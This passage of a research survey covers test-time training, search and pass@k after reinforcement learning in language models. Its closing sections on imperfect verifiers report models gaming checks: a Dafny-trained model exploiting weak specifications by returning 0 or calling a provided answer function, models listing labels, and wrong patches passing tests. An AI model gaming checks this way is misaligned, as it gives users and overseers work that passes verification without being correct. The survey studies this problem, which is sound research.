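With so few attempts, PACEvolve++ changes its training signal as the search progresses. At first, it compares each reward with the group's average, which helps the adviser learn which kinds of idea work. Later, when most proposals are small variations on a strong solution, it rewards an attempt according to how much it raises the best result in a small set. For $N$ attempts with rewards $g_1, \dots, g_N$, this later signal is

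$$\frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}} \sum_{\substack{|I|=k \\ i \in I}} \left(\max_{j \in I} g_j - \max_{j \in I \setminus \{i\}} g_j\right),$$

where $I$ runs over the sets of $k$ attempts that include attempt $i$. If three attempts score 5, 4 and 1, and $k=2$, their signals are about 1.67, 1 and 0. The attempt that scored 4 still gets credit because it would be the better of the two in a pair with the attempt that scored 1. PACEvolve++ puts both signals on the same scale and shifts gradually from the first to the second.

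Yan and colleagues compared this with an untrained adviser in the same search. On the recommendation problem and on predicting the effects of protein mutations, the trained adviser led to better final solutions. On a third problem, dividing work among the chips that run a large model, both reached about the same result, but the trained adviser needed half as many search iterations. This saving doesn't account for the compute used for training, and the experiments were too expensive to repeat.

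TTT-Discover's objective was the least stable of those tested for training the adviser. It concentrates the update on the best attempts, which is riskier with eight attempts than with the 64 that TTT-Discover compares at a time. An objective that works well when scoring is fast may therefore be a poor choice when each score takes minutes.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, divided the work similarly, with an 8-billion-parameter adviser and the much larger GLM-5.2 as the programmer. Their controls separate the benefit of this division from that of training:

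| Setup | Packing irregular shapes (higher is better) | TriMul, microseconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to write whole programs | 41.63 | 9,665 |
| Untrained adviser with large programmer | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained adviser with large programmer | 91.89 | 1,226 |

Most of the improvement over the first setup came from using a stronger model to write the code. Training the adviser then added 7 points on the packing problem and cut the TriMul runtime by 2.5%. A small change to the adviser's prompt, showing it a summary of a second earlier solution, had a larger effect on both problems. It lowered the packing score by about 10 points and cut the TriMul runtime by 5%.

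Training a small model to advise a large one costs less than training the large model that writes the code. With gpt-oss-120b writing the code, Jiang and colleagues spent about $120 on the packing problem and scored 83.19. Training gpt-oss-120b itself with TTT-Discover cost about $283 and scored 83.72, but that run also made four times as many attempts per step and ran for more steps.

Jiang and colleagues also timed the TriMul program that TTT-Discover had found. It took 1,262 microseconds with one version of the programming software and 1,164 with a later version, which is close to the published 1,161. Small differences between published runtimes may therefore be due to the software version as much as to the search.

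### What if the reward is only pass or fail?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues restricted TTT-Discover to continuous rewards and named sparse and pass-or-fail rewards as the most important direction for future work. If an attempt can only pass or fail, all attempts score the same until one passes. An objective that favors the best attempt therefore can't favor any of them until then, when a search for a single answer is already over.

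Developers can also create this problem by turning a continuous score into a pass-or-fail reward. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares several rewards for training at test time on three tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is the starting result and 1 is the best human result. Rewarding any attempt that beat the starting result averaged 0.210, and rewarding only attempts that beat the best so far averaged 0.290. A reward with several levels, whose threshold for success moved with the search's scores, averaged 1.033. A fixed threshold soon becomes too easy, and new records are too rare for the model to learn much from them, so a useful threshold has to stay near what the model can currently do.

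A program that checks answers may return more than a pass or fail, such as an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this feedback to train a model on a single coding question before any attempt has passed. After a failed attempt, the same model is given the question with the feedback added to its prompt. The method then trains the model without the feedback to match the token probabilities it produces with the feedback. This makes the parts of the attempt that look wrong given the feedback less likely, so training can improve the model even when every attempt fails.

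The experiments used Qwen3-8B on questions from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. On nine very hard questions, with 2,750 attempts, the probability of finding a solution was 53.2% with this training and 41.5% with independent attempts. Keeping the feedback in the prompt without training reached only 35.6%, probably in part because the feedback from hundreds of attempts no longer fit there. On 19 somewhat easier questions, training reached 78%, independent attempts 72.3%, and feedback in the prompt 68.4%.

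On the very hard questions, the advantage of training over independent attempts is about one question in nine. One question was solved only by training, after 321 attempts, which is direct evidence that training can find an answer that much longer sampling misses. The comparison counts attempts but not the extra compute used for training. It also includes only questions that at least one method solved, so the percentages would be lower on an unselected set of hard questions.

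Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, make the training problems instead. One copy of the model writes small programming problems related to the target, each with a reference program and tests, and another copy tries to solve them. For a target about common divisors of numbers in a list, the first copy might ask for the largest number that divides at least $K$ of them. Both copies train with GRPO. If the solver succeeds on a fraction $r$ of its attempts, the problem writer earns

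$$1 - 2\left|r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The reward is highest for problems the solver gets right half the time and falls to zero for those it always or never solves.

The method resembles AlphaProof's training on variants but uses no verifier for the target. It raised the share of correct answers among eight attempts by 35 percentage points. The test included only targets that Qwen3-8B had solved at least once in 512 attempts, so a long search with an exact verifier could already have solved them. The method did not help when the original model almost never found the right answer. The result therefore suggests that training can make a rare correct answer common when no verifier can identify it, but it doesn't show that training can find answers that search can't reach.

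### Does the model improve on other problems?

A run of TTT-Discover is meant to produce one solution, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat the trained model only as a means to find it. On this view, it doesn't matter if training makes the model worse at everything else. Training changes a small set of added weights, which a developer can remove afterward to restore the original model.

A solution found this way can be useful in other settings even if the trained model isn't. TTT-Discover measured its TriMul programs only on Nvidia's H100 chip during training, but the best one was also faster than any human entry on three other chips. On the older A100, it took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,532 for the best human program. These results don't show that the trained model would write better programs for other calculations.

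Wang and colleagues tested whether the model itself had improved. They took the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 steps of training on circle packing, froze its weights, and started a new search. On circle packing, it improved programs faster than either the original model or the runs that trained during the search, although its best result was slightly below the best from the runs with training.

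They then gave the same model problems it hadn't trained on. Its average results were clearly better than the original model's, and often matched or beat those of models trained on the new problems. Its best results improved only slightly. Training on one problem had therefore reduced the search needed on others. The evidence is limited to one small model and a few mathematical problems, all of which involve editing programs in the same format. The trained model also came from the best of the circle-packing runs.

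The model may have learned to search for better solutions or just to make fewer mistakes when editing. Wang and colleagues tested part of this by training the model on the third autocorrelation problem and rewarding any edit that had the right format and changed the program. The mean result was 1.678, about the same as search without training and worse than the 1.641 from training on real scores, so learning the format is not enough to produce the improvement.

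But that reward also counted programs that crashed or gave invalid solutions, so the model may have learned mainly to write code that works. Liu and colleagues found that training with TTT-Discover raised the share of valid programs, which suggests that learning to write working code is at least part of the benefit. That skill would be useful on other problems, but it is more modest than knowing which ideas to try.

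Developers who want a better model for later searches can train on many problems instead of one. *HarnessTTT* (2026) distinguishes training on a single target from fine-tuning on records of searches across many tasks, as the Finch developers did. *CURIO* (2026) makes a similar distinction for SimpleTES, which searches with fixed weights. The SimpleTES developers studied training on its search records separately. Wang and colleagues suggest a version of ThetaEvolve that trains on several targets together, such as packing different numbers of circles. This would make it easier to tell whether the model learns to search or only to repeat what worked on one problem.

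## Does search still help a language model after reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt. A user who can check answers may care more about the best of 100 attempts, and in some experiments the original model does better by that measure than the trained one. Extra attempts help both models, but researchers disagree about whether the trained model stays ahead as the number of attempts grows, and about what it means if it doesn't.

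### Where the original model overtakes the trained one

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues measured pass@k for many models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion to versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, sampling temperature and limit of 16,384 tokens. They also ran similar comparisons on programming problems and on mathematics questions with images.

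The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell as training went on.

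Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but adds no new ones. Several further measurements support this. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The original model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although that test covered only two problems.

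Lucky guesses can't explain the original model's coverage of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to these problems. The original model had solved 25 of them, and for 24 at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23.

Unlike models trained with RLVR, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version at every number of attempts. Those traces could contain methods that the smaller model would almost never have found on its own, whereas RLVR trains a model only on its own attempts.

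### Which crossovers are real?

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance. Yang therefore tests the difference between them on the same problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ before training and $q$ afterward, the trained model's average lead is

$$D(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k - (1-q)^k\right].$$

Estimates of $D(k)$ at neighboring values of $k$ reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each point can mislead. Yang instead gives each problem a random weight, keeps that weight the same for every $k$, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the whole curve varies. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. A crossover counts as real only if the band is entirely above zero at some number of attempts and entirely below zero at a larger number.

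Few published crossovers pass this test. Yang examined nine public models with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Only one crossover passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of models tested. The curves crossed for all four of the models that Yue and colleagues had also used, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but for three the evidence was too weak to establish a loss.

A test's failure to detect a loss doesn't establish that the original models were no better. Yang estimates that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size the data suggested for ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a long reinforcement learning run. All four models from Yue and colleagues' study also moved in the same direction, which is some evidence for a small loss.

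Token limits can hide a crossover, as the earlier comparison at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens showed, but they can also make a trained model look worse. On programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, neither of two trained models did worse than their original model by a statistically significant margin. When Yang cut the limit to 2,000, both did worse than the original at every number of attempts up to 64, because the trained models ran out of tokens more often.

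The cleanest comparison uses a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems, none of which appears in the training set of DeepScaleR, one of the models tested. Each model made 128 attempts at every problem:

| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, between 11 and 61 attempts |
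| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

So crossovers happen for some models but not all. The losses at 128 attempts are much smaller than the gains at one attempt. The two larger models differ from the smaller ones in training data and method as well as size, so we can't tell from the table whether larger models generally avoid the loss.

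### What happens to the lost problems?

With 128 attempts per problem, a trained model's lead over its original model depends only on how many problems it gains and loses. DeepScaleR solved 12 problems that its original model had missed, but failed on 33 that the original had solved at least once. The net loss of 21 is 2% of the 1,060 problems. ProRL gained 11 and lost 33.

On these lost problems, the trained models usually finish their reasoning and repeat the same wrong answer. Yang found that the most common wrong answer made up between 51% and 58% of their attempts. In half of the cases, that answer was also the original model's most common wrong answer. On one problem, whose answer is 179/250, a trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. Its reasoning sometimes reached the step needed for the right answer and then abandoned it.

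Chance accounts for some of the losses. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, a second set of 128 attempts will miss it 37% of the time, even without any training. Of the 27 problems that the original model had solved exactly once, ProRL failed on 44% and DeepScaleR on 59%, so many of those failures may be due to chance. But in an earlier test of ProRL with a 16,000-token limit, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved even after 4,352 attempts each.

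Giving ProRL part of a correct solution seldom helped. Yang took nine problems that the original model could solve but ProRL persistently could not, and started ProRL's answer with the opening of the original model's correct reasoning. With up to 128 tokens of that reasoning, no attempt succeeded. With 4,096 tokens, which covered nearly the whole solution in most cases, 17% of attempts succeeded. ProRL's weights were fixed in this test, so unlike a model in PrefixRL training, it couldn't learn from the few attempts that succeeded.

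The trained model did better on most hard problems. For problems that the original model had solved only once and the trained model still solved, the median success rate was seven times as high as before. Yang attributes the crossovers to the 3.1% of problems on this benchmark for which training reinforced a wrong answer. Removing those problems from the data eliminates both supported crossovers, but removing the same number of the hardest problems that the original model solved doesn't.

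Yang also trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts at each. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the original model at between 178 and 234 attempts, although only one of these four crossovers passed the full test. At 4,096 attempts, the four versions solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the original. A fifth version, fine-tuned on written solutions, never fell behind and solved 24 more problems than the original at 4,096 attempts.

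The fine-tuned version had access to correct solutions from outside the model and the GRPO versions did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. But the GRPO versions also became much more repetitive. In 256 attempts at a problem, the original model gave 18.2 different final answers on average, the fine-tuned version 8.6, and the GRPO versions about 4. If most attempts repeat one answer, a verifier has fewer candidates to choose from.

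### A trained agent that gains from further search

The clearest evidence that the gains compound comes from agents that search document collections. *KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, describes training the open model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions with a tool that retrieves passages. The model generated its own training questions, attempted each one eight times, and trained on those it sometimes answered correctly. The improved model then generated the data for the next round.

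One version was trained for three rounds on TREC-Biogen, a benchmark that requires reports on biomedical questions. A report's score is the share of the expected facts it contains. After training, the model's average score with one attempt matched the original model's best score from eight attempts, and its best of two beat the original model's best of 16.

If training had only copied best-of-8 perfectly, two attempts by the trained model would have equaled 16 by the original. The reported result is slightly better, so at this point on the curve, the benefits of training and search at least multiply when measured in attempts. But the comparison stops at 16 attempts, and the supported crossovers in the competition problems could lie anywhere up to about 60, so a later crossover is still possible.

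Measured in points, search helped the trained model less. Another version, also called KARL, trained for two rounds on two benchmarks. At test time it wrote several answers in parallel, read them all, and combined them into one. Its scores on TREC-Biogen were:

| | One attempt | 20 parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0 | 80.8 |
| KARL | 80.2 | 86.7 |

Search added 14.8 points before training and 6.5 afterward, a difference of 8.3 points. The trained model, KARL, had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because search recovered 44% of the score that the original model had missed and only 33% of what KARL had missed. With search, KARL still scored higher than the original model, so the two methods complement each other, but their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

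KARL's lead also shrank on the other benchmark it had trained on, from 13.8 points to at most 5.9. On four benchmarks outside its training, its lead started at only 1.9 to 3.3 points, and it still led by at least 1.9 on each with 20 parallel attempts. Search after training therefore remained useful on other kinds of questions, where training had helped less.

In the KARL experiments, search helped more after reinforcement learning than after imitation. The developers also fine-tuned the original model to imitate the answers of two specialized agents, each trained on one of the benchmarks. On the benchmarks outside training, more parallel attempts raised the imitating model's average only from 59.4 to 59.6, while KARL's average rose from 53.7 with one attempt to 63.0 with 20. Yang's runs showed the opposite, with fine-tuning preserving more variety. The source of the fine-tuning data may explain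 the difference, since Yang used people's solutions and KARL's developers used answers from a few specialized agents.

*KARL* also tests whether training goes beyond sharpening. The original model failed some training-style questions in all 16 attempts, and the developers excluded such questions from training. A trained version answered 37% of them correctly at least once in 16 new attempts. Part of this improvement would have happened without training, because a model with a 5% success rate fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Running the original model another 16 times on these questions would have shown how much.

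Comparing models by number of attempts also ignores that attempts can become cheaper after training. On the questions that required the longest searches, the typical attempt used to collect training data fell from 50 steps to 20 after one round. KARL scores about 6 points higher than the original model across all six benchmarks and costs less per question, so it can make more attempts on the same budget.

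### Can training reach answers that 1,024 attempts miss?

For most language models, nobody knows whether a solution that appears after training was already in the original model's data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Each symbol can expand into certain strings, and any of those strings can contract back into the symbol. The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol, writing out one step at a time, within 256 tokens.

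The problems came in five levels. At the easiest level, the ordinary solution just fit within the limit, and each further level required one more step. With 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level, the original model solved 10 problems at the first level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third, and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

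The original model failed in all of its roughly 33,000 attempts at the two hardest levels. This rules out an average success rate above about one in 11,000, but doesn't show that the probability of success was zero. In practice, however, training let search find solutions that the original model had missed with 64 times as many attempts.

The trained model solved these problems by taking shortcuts. Suppose the rules allow "ae" to contract to "c", and "bc" to contract to "a". The model can then learn to turn "bae" into "a" in one step instead of two. It also learned to carry out two independent contractions at once. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so the model could also have earned it with invalid steps.

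Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step because they knew all the rules. Early in training, successful answers mostly used ordinary steps. Valid shortcuts became more common than ordinary steps after about 12,500 updates, and by the end the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier. Invalid shortcuts stayed rare.

A second model, trained by rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh attempts from the current model at every update, improved faster at first and then leveled off. It also tried many shortcuts, but a large share of them broke the rules. Because both methods used fresh attempts at the same kinds of problems, the result suggests that GRPO's use of failed attempts accounts for much of its advantage. Chaudhry's experiment with number puzzles had left that possibility open.

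The difference follows from how the two methods treat a bad step inside a successful answer. In a group of $G$ attempts with $n$ successes, let $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures contain a certain shortcut. GRPO makes the shortcut more likely only if

$$\frac{k^+}{n} > \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in more failures than successes. Fine-tuning only on the successes teaches the model to copy it.

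Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They used made-up names for the logical operations, taught the model to remove one operation at a time, and then trained it with GRPO. Again, the ordinary solutions to the harder problems were too long for the token limit. At four levels of increasing difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of these with 1,024 attempts. Every step in the trained model's successful answers was valid.

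GRPO had required two kinds of shortcut, and in the audit the model applied both correctly to every relevant test circuit, with new variable names. It also used a third, closely related shortcut that nobody had taught or required, correctly in 7 of 9 cases. It never used a fourth, structurally different one in 11 opportunities.

These problems were hard because the straightforward solution was too long for the token limit. With a higher limit, the original models might have solved many of them step by step. So the experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into a shorter method, but weaker evidence that it can supply an idea the model lacks. Shorter methods still help a later search because it can fit more attempts into the same number of tokens.

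The model's earlier training limited which shortcuts it could learn through reinforcement learning. When the original model had mostly seen contractions one at a time instead of in chains, it learned few shortcuts, even when contractions made up the same share of its training data. This may be one reason why reinforcement learning extends some models' coverage but only makes others more likely to give answers they could already find.

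### Does it matter what came before?

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked whether sharpening depends on when reinforcement learning begins. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of text and saved copies during training. Starting from each copy, they compared applying reinforcement learning directly with the usual sequence of training on written solutions first.

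On GSM8K, direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Pass@1 rose from about 2% to 18% for a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, although some runs from such early copies failed to improve. When fine-tuning came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 considerably. Reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly but raised pass@1 further. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning refined those solutions.

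The order of training can't be the whole explanation for sharpening. Yue and colleagues also found crossovers in mathematics experiments with models that had gone straight to reinforcement learning. Those crossovers often came after more than 32 attempts, the most that Bansal and colleagues tested. A model can improve at both 1 and 32 attempts and still fall behind at 200, as the GRPO versions in Yang's controlled runs did.

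After the first 10 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning roughly matched the full sequence at 1, 8 and 32 attempts. The full sequence gained its coverage during fine-tuning, while the direct route gained it during reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning looks like expansion or sharpening therefore depends partly on which earlier model it is compared with.

The number of written solutions per problem also affected coverage. With about 23 instead of one, fine-tuning alone did better at 8 and 32 attempts than either route with reinforcement learning. If a developer plans to search later, several different solutions to each problem, where they exist, can help more than another stage of training.

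### How much of the gain is longer reasoning?

Reinforcement learning often makes a model write much longer answers. Within a longer answer, the model can search by trying several approaches one after another, so a higher score with one attempt may come partly from using more computation to answer.

Toby Ord compared reasoning models with ordinary ones to try to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, he attributes 6 percentage points of the gain to training with the length of the answer held fixed and 28 points to longer reasoning. By this division, about 82% of the improvement requires extra computation for every answer.

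Gwern proposed, for o1 and o3, that one model's long reasoning can become training data for the next. Later models may then need less compute to gain the same 28 points. The gap between two released models also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because the models can differ in their data and in other parts of their training. The ability to make good use of a long answer may itself come from training, in which case neither part of the gain would exist without the other.

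An experiment on a single model avoids comparing different releases. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on the MATH benchmark with a prompt that suppresses its usual long reasoning. After 40 steps of GRPO, accuracy rose by 26.4 points and the average answer grew from about 600 tokens to more than 2,000.

They wanted to know how much of this gain was an old habit returning. For the model before training, they calculated which small changes to the weights would alter its outputs the most. The tool for this is the *Fisher information matrix*,

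$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[g\,g^\top\right], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where the average runs over the model's own attempts. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ in direction $v$ changes the model's output distribution by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, v^\top F v$. The directions with the largest values are therefore those in which the model's behavior shifts most easily. The calculation uses no correct answers and no rewards.

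Moving the weights once along the most sensitive direction made answers 4.2 times as long and raised accuracy by 13.8 points, about half of GRPO's gain. Lin and colleagues used a GRPO-trained model to decide how far to move, so they found only the direction without rewards. They also split GRPO's change to the weights into two parts. The part within the six most sensitive directions gave 15.7 points of improvement and nearly all of the added length. Restoring the rest added another 8 to 12 points.

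About 60% of the early gain thus came from restoring long reasoning that the model could already do. The rest included better recovery from errors. Lin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the success rate when the model had only a few attempts, which they attribute to a shift in probability among answers it could already produce. This agrees with the sharpening account, but the model is small, and its prompt had suppressed a skill that reinforcement learning could easily restore.

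Training sometimes brought out short answers rather than long reasoning. When the prompt asked for a direct answer within 32 tokens, GRPO made the same model's answers shorter, and so did moving along the most sensitive direction. Ord's division may therefore differ with another prompt or token limit, even for the same model.

### Training a model for later search

Some simple changes to training or sampling do little to preserve coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 attempts per problem during training also helped a little but did not prevent the crossover. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

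A more direct remedy is to train for pass@k itself. For a problem with success rate $p$, the gradient of pass@k is

$$\nabla_\theta\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning follows $\nabla_\theta p$, so the factor in front is the weight the new objective gives each problem relative to ordinary training. For $k=64$, this weight is about 34 when the model solves the problem 1% of the time, 0.08 at 10%, and practically zero at 50%. Problems that a search would solve anyway therefore have almost no effect on training.

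This objective gives the model less incentive to solve a problem on the first attempt. Ousherovitch and Tewari's *Compute Aligned Training*, which applies the same idea to fine-tuning, raised pass@64 on MATH but lowered pass@1. The objective also can't help once every attempt fails, so it would have to protect a rare solution before training replaced it with a repeated wrong answer.

Another way to keep rare solutions is to combine reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written solutions. At each step, Bansal and colleagues calculated one update from GRPO and another from fine-tuning on a written solution, then applied the average. Among methods that used one written solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 from every saved copy of the model, but it gave lower pass@1 than either direct reinforcement learning or fine-tuning alone. Like reference-guided fine-tuning, it needs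 solutions from another source.

All of these methods assume that a verifier will pick out the correct attempt. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Kusha Sareen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL$^V$, which trains the model to do part of this selection itself. During reinforcement learning, a verifier marks every attempt as right or wrong, and RL$^V$ uses those marks to teach the same model to judge solutions while it learns to write them. At test time, the model makes several attempts and uses its own judgments to choose the final answer.

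Sareen and colleagues report that RL$^V$ raised accuracy on MATH by more than 20% with parallel attempts and used test-time computation 8 to 32 times as efficiently as the same reinforcement learning without the added training. This gain comes from choosing better among the attempts, so it can appear even if pass@k stays the same.

*KARL* trained a separate judge instead. The judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned from finished attempts to predict whether a partial attempt would end in a correct answer. At each step of a new search, the agent proposed two continuations and kept the one the judge scored higher. Running 17 such searches and taking a vote weighted by the judge's scores raised accuracy on a benchmark of hard-to-find facts from 59.6% to 70.4%. The weighted vote did better than either an unweighted vote or the single attempt the judge scored highest.

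## What goes wrong when the verifier is imperfect or missing?

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and another two attempts out of 1,000 are wrong but pass the check. Two thirds of the answers that the verifier accepts are then wrong. Searching longer raises the chance of finding an answer that passes, from 26% with 100 attempts to 95% with 1,000, but that answer still has only a one in three chance of being correct.

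If correct attempts that pass appear with probability $c$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, the wrong share of accepted answers is

$$\frac{f}{c+f}.$$

On an easy problem with $c = 0.5$ and the same $f = 0.002$, only 0.4% of accepted answers are wrong. So a verifier that looks nearly perfect on easy problems can still fail on problems that need a long search.

At these rates, one attempt at each of 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones gives about 505 accepted answers, of which 4 are wrong. If the search instead makes up to 1,000 attempts per problem and stops at the first accepted answer, it collects about 1,950 answers, of which 638 are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.8% to 33%, although the verifier hasn't changed.

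A model that learned to reproduce these accepted answers perfectly would give a wrong answer that the verifier accepts in two out of three attempts at a hard problem, up from two in 1,000. This damage is easy to overlook because the model's accuracy would also improve greatly, to one in three. Another search with the same verifier would still return a wrong answer two times in three.

### Searching with weak tests

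In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this problem on HumanEval. They had each model attempt every task at least 200 times, used the original tests as the verifier, and ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One program also wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

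Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For some models, the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of search with those tests could match GPT-4o's accuracy. The share of false acceptances also rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and later acceptances came from hard ones. This share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for Code Llama.

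Stroebl and colleagues also studied when to stop searching. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, an accepted answer is worth using only when $c > 4f$. At that ratio of harm to benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computation. They expected false acceptances to limit training on search results too, but did not train a model to test this.

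### Wrong answers, invalid reasoning and wrong goals

The program that mishandled decimals is an example of a false acceptance, a wrong answer that passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors published up to September 2026. In one study, an automated attacker looked for false acceptances in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, it found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests.

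An answer can also be right while the reasoning behind it is invalid. In an experiment by Helff and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples, but the checker tested only the labels. After RLVR, the models often just listed each example's label, which doesn't help with new examples. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Catching it requires checking the steps as well as the answer, as in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments.

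Finally, the score can measure the wrong thing even when the check is exact. Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true or impossible to prove.

### Learning to satisfy a weak specification

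*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) shows how a badly stated goal can affect training. Tan used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that code meets the programmer's specification of what it must do. Tan trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 618 tasks. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it did neither or changed the specification.

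| | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not measured | 0.022 |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

In the last 70 steps, the reward kept rising on the training tasks but fell on the 265 validation tasks, a sign of over-optimization.

Because of the partial credit, the average reward of 0.581 is slightly higher than the share of programs that verified. Programs that only compile can add at most 0.1 each, so at least 53% must have verified.

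But Tan read the logged attempts at five validation tasks and found that the model had learned to exploit weak specifications, so some of its proofs were little evidence that it could solve the tasks. The specification for a task about packing cowbells required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. The specification for a task about the area of a farm included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the total gain came from such shortcuts.

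Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications were faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. In a new run on these tasks, validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A later run ended with 31.1% of validation tasks verified, which Tan presents as a rise in the verified pass rate from 9.7%. But the 9.7% is the earlier run's average reward, which could be 0.097 even if no program verified, as long as 97% compiled. The later run also used a 30-billion-parameter model and allowed four attempts with error messages in between. Its own starting point, 5.4%, is a better baseline.

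### How much error can training tolerate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to cause the error. Random errors mostly slow training down. If a verifier accepts wrong attempts with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, the expected reward of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by

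$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

GRPO compares attempts with one another, so it still pushes in the right direction on average as long as $J$ is positive.

In one cited experiment, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions gave $J = 0.2$, but Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another experiment, reversing the rewards for just 10% of individual attempts, instead of whole questions, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

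The Qwen result may exaggerate how much noise is harmless. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. There is evidence that its earlier training data included many of the benchmark's questions. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

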